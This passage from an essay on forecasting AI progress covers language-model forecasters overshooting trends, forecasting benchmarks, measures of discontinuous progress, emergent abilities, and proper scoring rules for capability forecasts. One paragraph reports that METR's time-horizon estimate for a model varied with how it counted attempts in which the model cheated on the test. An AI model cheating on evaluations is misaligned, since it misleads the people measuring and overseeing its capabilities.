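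The lack of labels on the data may matter more. A person who knows that a series shows measles cases also knows that outbreaks end. Labelling the data weakened the reversal for measles and removed it for COVID-19, but it didn't help with hyperinflation. When asked directly, four models identified the economic crisis in 46 of 48 answers, so they could produce the relevant information, but their forecasts didn't reliably reflect it. If a test names a historical episode, a model may also reproduce the outcome from its training data instead of forecasting it.

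The newest model in the experiments is Claude Opus 4.6. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) uses newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to forecast the progress of AI training runs. That is a different task from forecasting an epidemic whose growth suddenly stops, so it is still unknown whether newer models overshoot in such cases.

### Later benchmarks

Several later benchmarks couldn't detect the reversal if it occurred. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) uses yes/no questions, such as whether UK growth will exceed 0.6%, and reports the Brier Index. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) uses the CRPS and reports that three language models beat three specialised forecasting models. But it combines the scores for different variables with a geometric mean, which greatly reduces the effect of large errors. For example,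 three scores of 10 and one of 100,000 have an ordinary average of about 25,000 but a geometric mean of 100.

More capable models do not always have better Brier scores. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) tested four Claude models on prediction-market questions and found that they all scored near 0.19, only 0.024 to 0.033 better than a base-rate forecast. Newer and larger versions did not score significantly better, and Opus 4.6 scored significantly worse than Opus 4.1.

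*CivWorldBench* (2026), another benchmark of simulated worlds, found that models changed their forecasts as much after placebo edits to a world as after real ones. This different kind of overreaction fits the idea that models respond too strongly to what they read, but the experiment didn't test what happens when growth stops.

Merrill and colleagues also worry that developers who train models on yes/no accuracy will leave the overshoot uncorrected. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) shows that the choice of training score matters, even among proper scores. On 965 new yes/no questions, the model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, and the one trained on the logarithmic score had the best logarithmic score. A similar experiment with numerical forecasts is needed to show whether training on the CRPS reduces overshooting.

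Some contests already include numerical questions. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a Metaculus contest with 297 questions, including one on how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the questions and did better than the leading bots. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to add quantile questions and a new round of superforecaster forecasts to ForecastBench in autumn 2026. These additions would allow the benchmark's first test of whether parity on yes/no questions extends to whole distributions.

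## How should forecasts of sudden AI capability gains be scored?

The CRPS and the logarithmic score work as well for AI capabilities as for rainfall or hospital admissions, but most of the difficulty comes before the scoring. Progress can look gradual on one test and sudden on another, and evaluators can get very different results for the same model. Many of the forecasts people care about most concern dates that may be decades away.

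### How large a jump is a discontinuity?

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study by a group that researches the future of AI, measures a sudden advance by how many years early it came:

$$\text{size in years} = \frac{\text{gain since the last record}}{\text{earlier gain per year}} - \text{years since the last record}.$$

Suppose the last record was 600 units five years ago, progress had been 2 units a year, and the new record is 800. The gain equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of more than 100 years large. A discontinuity is robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record is well outside any plausible continuation of it.

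The group examined 38 trends, from ship sizes to explosives, and found at least one large, robust jump in 12 of them. It had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so 12 in 38 is closer to an upper limit than a typical rate. The best chess programs showed no jump of more than ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, a neural network that cut error rates in a 2012 image-recognition contest, also showed no such jump when compared with the contest's previous two years.

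The size of a jump depends on the curve one fits to the past. The tonnage of Royal Navy battleships jumped more than ten years ahead of the trend 11 times if one fits a linear or exponential curve to earlier growth, but never if one fits a hyperbolic curve, which steepens even faster. The size also depends on the quantity measured. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per weight of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in energy per dollar.

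The base rate that forecasters take from these counts depends heavily on whether they count jumps per data point or per year. Large, robust jumps made up 1.4% of new data points but came only about once per thousand years of each trend. For a benchmark that sets ten new records a year, the first figure implies a 13% chance of such a jump each year and the second implies 0.1%. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* sets aside quantities that start from zero, because their first step would count as infinitely many years of progress.

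Recent AI data also fit more than one trend. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks their *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) compares METR's exponential curve with one that levels off. The two give similar projections until July 2026 and then separate, so a later result could exceed the projection that levels off but fall short of the exponential one.

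A lasting change of pace may never produce a single large jump. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) lists, among AI companies' own danger thresholds, a model that speeds up progress to five times the trend rate for at least three months. Three months at that rate would put progress one year ahead of trend, which AI Impacts wouldn't count as even a moderate discontinuity. In simulations, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) could detect a doubling of the pace about three months after it began, so a question about whether the pace has doubled by June should resolve after June.

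### Can the choice of metric create a jump?

In 2022, researchers described "emergent abilities" that small language models lacked and larger ones suddenly had. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came mostly from how researchers scored the answers.

Suppose a model must produce a ten-digit number and independently gets each digit right with probability $p$. Its chance of getting the whole number right is $p^{10}$, while the expected number of wrong digits is $10(1-p)$.

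| Chance per digit | Whole answer correct | Wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% | 4 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 3 |
| 80% | 10.7% | 2 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 1 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

The number of wrong digits falls steadily, but the share of correct answers barely changes at first and then rises sharply. A small test makes the rise look even more abrupt. With 100 questions, the model in the first row has about a 55% chance of getting none right and appearing to have no ability.

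Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed both effects on arithmetic problems with OpenAI's GPT-3 family. When they counted wrong digits, the same answers showed smooth improvement as the models got larger, and testing on more questions revealed that even the small models did better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing metrics. Some apparent jumps in the performance of Google's LaMDA models on multiple-choice questions disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score instead.

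#### Jumps that survive a smoother metric

Later work found that this explanation doesn't cover every case. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points to tasks such as modular arithmetic that still show breaks under continuous metrics. It also criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-Bench for jumps, which divides the total improvement by the typical step between models. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% give only 8.5, which is too low to count as emergent, although the last step is obviously a jump.

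In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models and compared their test results with their *loss*, a measure of how badly they predict text. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. Accuracy then climbed gradually, and so did the probability the models gave to the correct answer. A forecaster who had extrapolated from the flat part of the curve would have missed this improvement, even though it was gradual.

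The Brier score improved even before the loss reached 2.2, but Du and colleagues warn that this doesn't necessarily mean the models had become better at identifying the right answers. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its probability on a random option has an expected score of 1.5 (adding the squared errors for all four options), while one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. A model can therefore halve its expected Brier score just by replacing confident guesses with equal probabilities, so a smooth Brier curve is weak evidence that an ability grew smoothly.

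Whether a model gains a capability also depends partly on chance. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models on addition hundreds of times, changing only the random starting point. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that could add numbers longer than those in training and one that mostly couldn't. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, while the most common result jumped. Both groups remained visible under a continuous measure of error.

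Zhao and colleagues found a similar split when they partly reset and retrained a small language model 80 times. They couldn't repeat full training runs of large models, so it is uncertain how far this applies to the largest systems. If the same split occurs there, a forecaster who gives a run a 30% chance of success should put about 30% on a high score and nearly 70% on a low one, with little in between.

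Averages can also hide real jumps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a model may learn each of many skills abruptly while its overall loss falls smoothly, because it learns them at different times.

The right metric for scoring a forecast depends on what the forecast is for. An accountant has no use for a sum with one wrong digit, so a jump in correct answers matters to her even if the underlying progress was smooth. A forecaster can still reason about accuracy per digit. If she gives equal chances to 70%, 80% and 90% accuracy per digit, she should give equal chances to 2.8%, 10.7% and 34.9% accuracy on whole ten-digit answers. The long upper tail in the whole-answer forecast comes from ordinary uncertainty about gradual progress.

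### How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four AI benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reviewed the first results. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind had predicted 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and the best model reached 50.3%. They had predicted 57.1% on MMLU, and the result was about 68%. Both results were far into the tails of the combined forecasts. Progress was slower than expected on a third benchmark, which tests whether image classifiers withstand deliberate interference.

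The MATH result came out on the day the question closed, and that timing determined which forecast scored better. With the new result, the 12.7% forecast was off by 37.6 points, while a forecast of "no change" from the previous best of about 7% was off by 43.4. If the question had closed a day earlier, the 12.7% forecast would have been off by 5.8 points and "no change" would have been exactly right.

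Even this shock was modest on AI Impacts' scale. The forecasters had expected a gain of 5.8 points in about ten months. At that rate, the actual gain of 43.4 points would have taken over six years, so it came between five and six years early. A perfect score would have been only about 13 years early. Benchmark scores start too high and approach the maximum too quickly for a ten-year threshold to be much use.

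Hypermind typically pays forecasters according to a proper scoring rule, but Steinhardt's review looked at medians and intervals instead of reporting scores. The platform also limited how wide a forecast could be. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 40% chance that, without this limit, his 90% interval for MMLU would have contained the result. For MATH, he thought the result would very probably still have been above his 95th percentile.

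*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) found a better record the next year. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of Metaculus were close to the actual results on both benchmarks, while Hypermind's were again far too low on MMLU. He ranked Metaculus and himself above AI experts and superforecasters from another tournament. But that tournament had asked about 2024, which hadn't arrived, so he judged its forecasts partly by the probability Metaculus then gave that they would be too low. Metaculus was one of the forecasters being ranked, so its forecast is a poor substitute for the outcome.

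#### Experts and superforecasters

That tournament was the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 169 participants. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. They differed on AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had put on the results of three benchmarks, and I have added the logarithmic scores.

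| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters | Log score, experts | Log score, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 1.54 | 2.38 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 1.39 | 2.63 |
| QuALITY (reading) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 0.83 | 1.60 |

The experts lead by 2.85 points in total. If the three results were independent, that lead would favour the experts by about 17 to 1, but better language models drove all three. If the results amounted to a single surprise, the odds would be only between about 2 and 3.5 to 1. All three surprises were also in the same direction, which helps anyone who expects fast progress, whether or not they can predict when it will come.

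A separate Metaculus tournament on AI progress used a proper scoring rule, but Metaculus awarded prizes by rank, which weakens the incentive to forecast honestly. By early 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had resolved. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, found in a review that the combined forecast had narrowly beaten chance and done worse than on Metaculus's other numerical questions. Some of the questions had little to do with AI capabilities, such as one about a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

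#### A forecast still waiting for its outcome

*Introducing LEAP* describes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year survey of experts, superforecasters and the public that the Forecasting Research Institute now runs. (The panel is unrelated to the LEAP method for combining language models' estimates.) In 2026 the panel forecast the best 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, as of the end of the year. The groups' medians were between 3 and 3.5 hours. On 8 May a model reached 3 hours 6 minutes, so the record needs to rise by only 13% before January to pass the highest median.

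Part of the CRPS for this question can already be calculated. The record can't decrease, so the outcome will exceed every threshold below 3.1 hours, and the Brier scores for those thresholds are already known. But publishing an interim ranking based on these partial scores would be a mistake. Someone who had forecast 1,000 hours would have a perfect score so far, because she could only be penalized at thresholds that are still unresolved.

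### What if evaluators disagree about the result?

A forecast's score depends on how the outcome is measured. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two results for the same model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC-AGI-3 tests models on unfamiliar interactive puzzles, and the results differed because of the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test. Suppose a forecaster had given a 20% chance that some model would score above 80% that month. Her Brier score would be 0.04 based on the 62.7% result and 0.64 based on the 99.9% result.

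METR's June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol gives an even wider range for the model's time horizon. It was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a bigger difference than most forecasters would expect from a year of progress.

People have disagreed before about which results should count. Steinhardt took 69.6% as the best MATH score for June 2023, but a later paper reported 84.3% for a model that could run code. One reader said nothing in the Metaculus question excluded this result. Another replied that the contest problems are meant for people without calculators, and that a program can solve many of them by trying every possible answer.

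If a question is ambiguous, a proper score rewards forecasters for predicting how the organiser will resolve it. Suppose a forecaster sees a 10% chance of success under strict rules and a 90% chance under lenient ones, and thinks the organiser is equally likely to use either. Her best report is 50%, from which readers learn almost nothing about the model. The organiser should specify in advance the harness, the tools allowed, the exact deadline and how cheating will be treated. If two rules are both reasonable, it is better to ask a separate question for each.

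Benchmarks also change while questions about them are open. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven models on the old and new versions of METR's test. On a logarithmic scale, differences between models were about 1.2 times as large on the new version, so a model with four times another's time horizon on the old test would have about 5.3 times on the new one. Joining the two series without adjusting for this could make progress appear to accelerate. The factor is imprecise because it is based on only seven models (the 95% interval is 1.02 to 1.39), and Costa estimates that detecting a 10% change of scale would take about 31 models.

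### Scoring a warning of a jump

Suppose everyone expects the best score on a benchmark to be 10% next year, but it could jump to 60%. Forecaster A gives the jump a 10% chance, and forecaster B gives it none. Between 10% and 60% there are 50 points of thresholds, so their CRPS values are:

| Outcome | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| No jump | $0.1^2 \times 50 = 0.5$ | 0 |
| Jump | $0.9^2 \times 50 = 40.5$ | 50 |

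Forecaster A gains 9.5 points if the jump happens and loses 0.5 if it doesn't. She has the better expected score only if the true chance of a jump is above 5%, as the twofold rule implies.

#### With a trend baseline

Now suppose that the score is 10% today but has been rising, and that the trend would take it to 25% next year. A jump would still take it to 60%. If the chance of a jump is 10%, the expected scores are:

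| Forecast | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|
| 10% for certain | 18.5 |
| 10% (90%) or 60% (10%) | 15.3 |
| 25% for certain | 3.5 |
| 25% (90%) or 60% (10%) | 3.15 |

A's forecast, in the second row, easily beats "no change". It would do so even if a jump were impossible, because she puts some probability above the current score and the score is sure to rise. She loses to the trend forecast however likely a jump is. If she adds her warning to the trend forecast, as in the last row, she beats the trend alone when the chance of a jump is above 5%, as before.

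#### On a log-odds scale

On a percentage scale, a step from 50% to 59% is equal to one from 90% to 99%, although the second removes nine-tenths of the remaining errors. Many researchers therefore prefer log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which stretches both ends of the scale. In log-odds, a step from 10% to 60% is 2.60 and the step from 90% to 99% is 2.40.

In the original example, A needs a true chance above 5% to beat B whether the scale is percentage points or log-odds. Both forecasters use only the two values that can occur, so changing the scale multiplies all four scores by the same number. The scale matters when a forecast overshoots. If A had put her 10% on a score of 99% instead of 60%, she would need a true chance above 8.9% in percentage points and above 13% in log-odds.

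The scale also changes what a trend predicts. A benchmark score that rose from 80% to 90% last year will reach 100% this year if it gains the same number of percentage points, but about 95% if its log-odds rise by the same amount. The log-odds forecast is more sensible near the top of the scale. But log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, so the scorer must decide beforehand how to treat zero and perfect scores. In a comparison of six models on MMLU and its harder successor, Costa found that differences between models appeared about the same size on both tests in log-odds but 31% larger on the harder test in percentage points.

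### When one release decides many questions

A single new model can set records on a dozen benchmarks in one day. Suppose forecasters A and B answer ten questions like the one above, and each jump has a true chance of 10%. A's expected total lead is 5 points. If the jumps are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one occurs and A finishes ahead. If all ten depend on one release, and so occur together or not at all, A's chance of finishing ahead is only 10%, although her expected lead is the same.

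A test of which forecaster is better should treat all the questions decided by the same model release as a single group. Questions that rely on the same source of data should also be grouped. Costa found that 73% of the quantitative results in his collection came from METR's time-horizon tests, so an error in that method could affect most of them.

An organiser can also separate the date of a release from its quality, by asking when a company will release its next model and what that model will score on a benchmark if it comes out this year. Forecasts on the second question aren't scored if there is no release this year. This doesn't bring back the forecaster's dilemma, because the forecaster knows the condition and does best by reporting what she believes will happen if it is met. But the condition mustn't depend on the result. Answers to "If the next model is a breakthrough, how high will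 it score?" would reveal little about whether a breakthrough was likely.

### Arrival dates that haven't come

Many forecasts give a probability distribution over the date of a milestone, such as the first AI system that can do most economically valuable work. Waiting for the milestone before scoring these forecasts would take too long, and scoring only forecasts of milestones that have already arrived would favour forecasters who predicted early dates.

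The *censored logarithmic score* avoids both problems. Let $f$ be the forecaster's density over arrival dates, $F(c)$ the probability she gave to an arrival by the scoring date $c$, and $t$ the actual arrival date:

$$\text{Score} = \begin{cases} -\ln f(t) & \text{if the milestone arrived by } c,\\ -\ln\big(1-F(c)\big) & \text{if it did not.}\end{cases}$$

This is the censored likelihood score with all dates up to $c$ as the region of interest, so it is proper. For example, one forecaster gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving each year if it hasn't arrived already, and another gives it 5%. With probabilities for whole years in place of a density, their scores after five years are:

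| Forecast | Not arrived | Arrived in year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% a year | 1.12 | 2.06 |
| 5% a year | 0.26 | 3.10 |

If the milestone hasn't arrived after five years, the slower forecaster leads by 0.86, which favours her by about 2.4 to 1. This is evidence against the faster forecast, but far from a refutation, because that forecast gave a 33% chance that the milestone would take more than five years.

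Counting only arrivals rewards forecasts that are too high. If 5% a year is correct, about 23% of such milestones will arrive within five years, and a forecaster who said 20% will score better on every one of them than one who said 5%. The censored score also includes the other 77%, on which the 20% forecaster scores worse.

A scorer can update the result every year without counting anything twice. The chance of an arrival in year 3 is $0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.2$, so the total penalty is the sum of the penalties for two years without an arrival and one year with an arrival. An organiser who wants to avoid infinite penalties can instead use a threshold-weighted CRPS that counts only dates up to $c$.

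Scores cannot yet distinguish between two forecasters who agree about the next five years but disagree about the following fifty. The definition of the milestone can matter even more than the date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, cites a survey whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

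#### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes rewarding forecasts that nobody can check yet by having each forecaster predict what other forecasters will say. In one of its experiments, people scored this way were as accurate as people scored with an ordinary proper score, and both groups were more accurate than a control group.

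The method is least suitable for a warning that hardly anyone shares. If a forecaster sees a 20% chance of a sudden gain but expects the others to say 2%, she can expect to score best by reporting 2%. Readers can also mistake a prediction about a panel for a prediction about the world. A forecast that 30% of experts will describe progress as rapid does not mean there is a 30% chance of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its first report on the expert panel because of an error involving a question that asked for predictions about a panel.

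### Scores or scenarios?

Sarma and colleagues argue that planners should treat forecasts of artificial general intelligence as scenarios to prepare for, rather than debate precise probabilities. The field has too few resolved forecasts to show who is well calibrated, and people with the same data still disagree widely. Governments prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. An official also can't tell from a 20% forecast whether a particular policy would change the risk.

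Those are good reasons not to base a policy on one probability, but scenario planning has no built-in way to reveal mistakes. A planner who has prepared for both fast and slow progress has made no prediction that could prove wrong, so she can't find out that she gave the fast case too little weight. Scored forecasts did reveal such an error, and a participant in the 2022 tournament cited the first MATH result as a warning not to underestimate progress. Preparation also costs money, and a government that can't prepare equally for everything has to judge which scenarios are more likely, even if it never writes the probabilities down.

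More short-term forecasts are also reaching their deadlines. For instance, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey that asked people to predict AI progress over a single year.

The two approaches can be combined through the triggers that Sarma and colleagues recommend, observable events that should make planners reconsider. Examples include an AI system completing software projects that last several weeks without help, and AI doing more than half of AI research. With a precise definition and a deadline, each trigger would make a yes/no question that forecasters could answer every year. Planners would then have a scored probability for each event that would change their plans, even though forecasts of the arrival of general intelligence itself still could not be scored.
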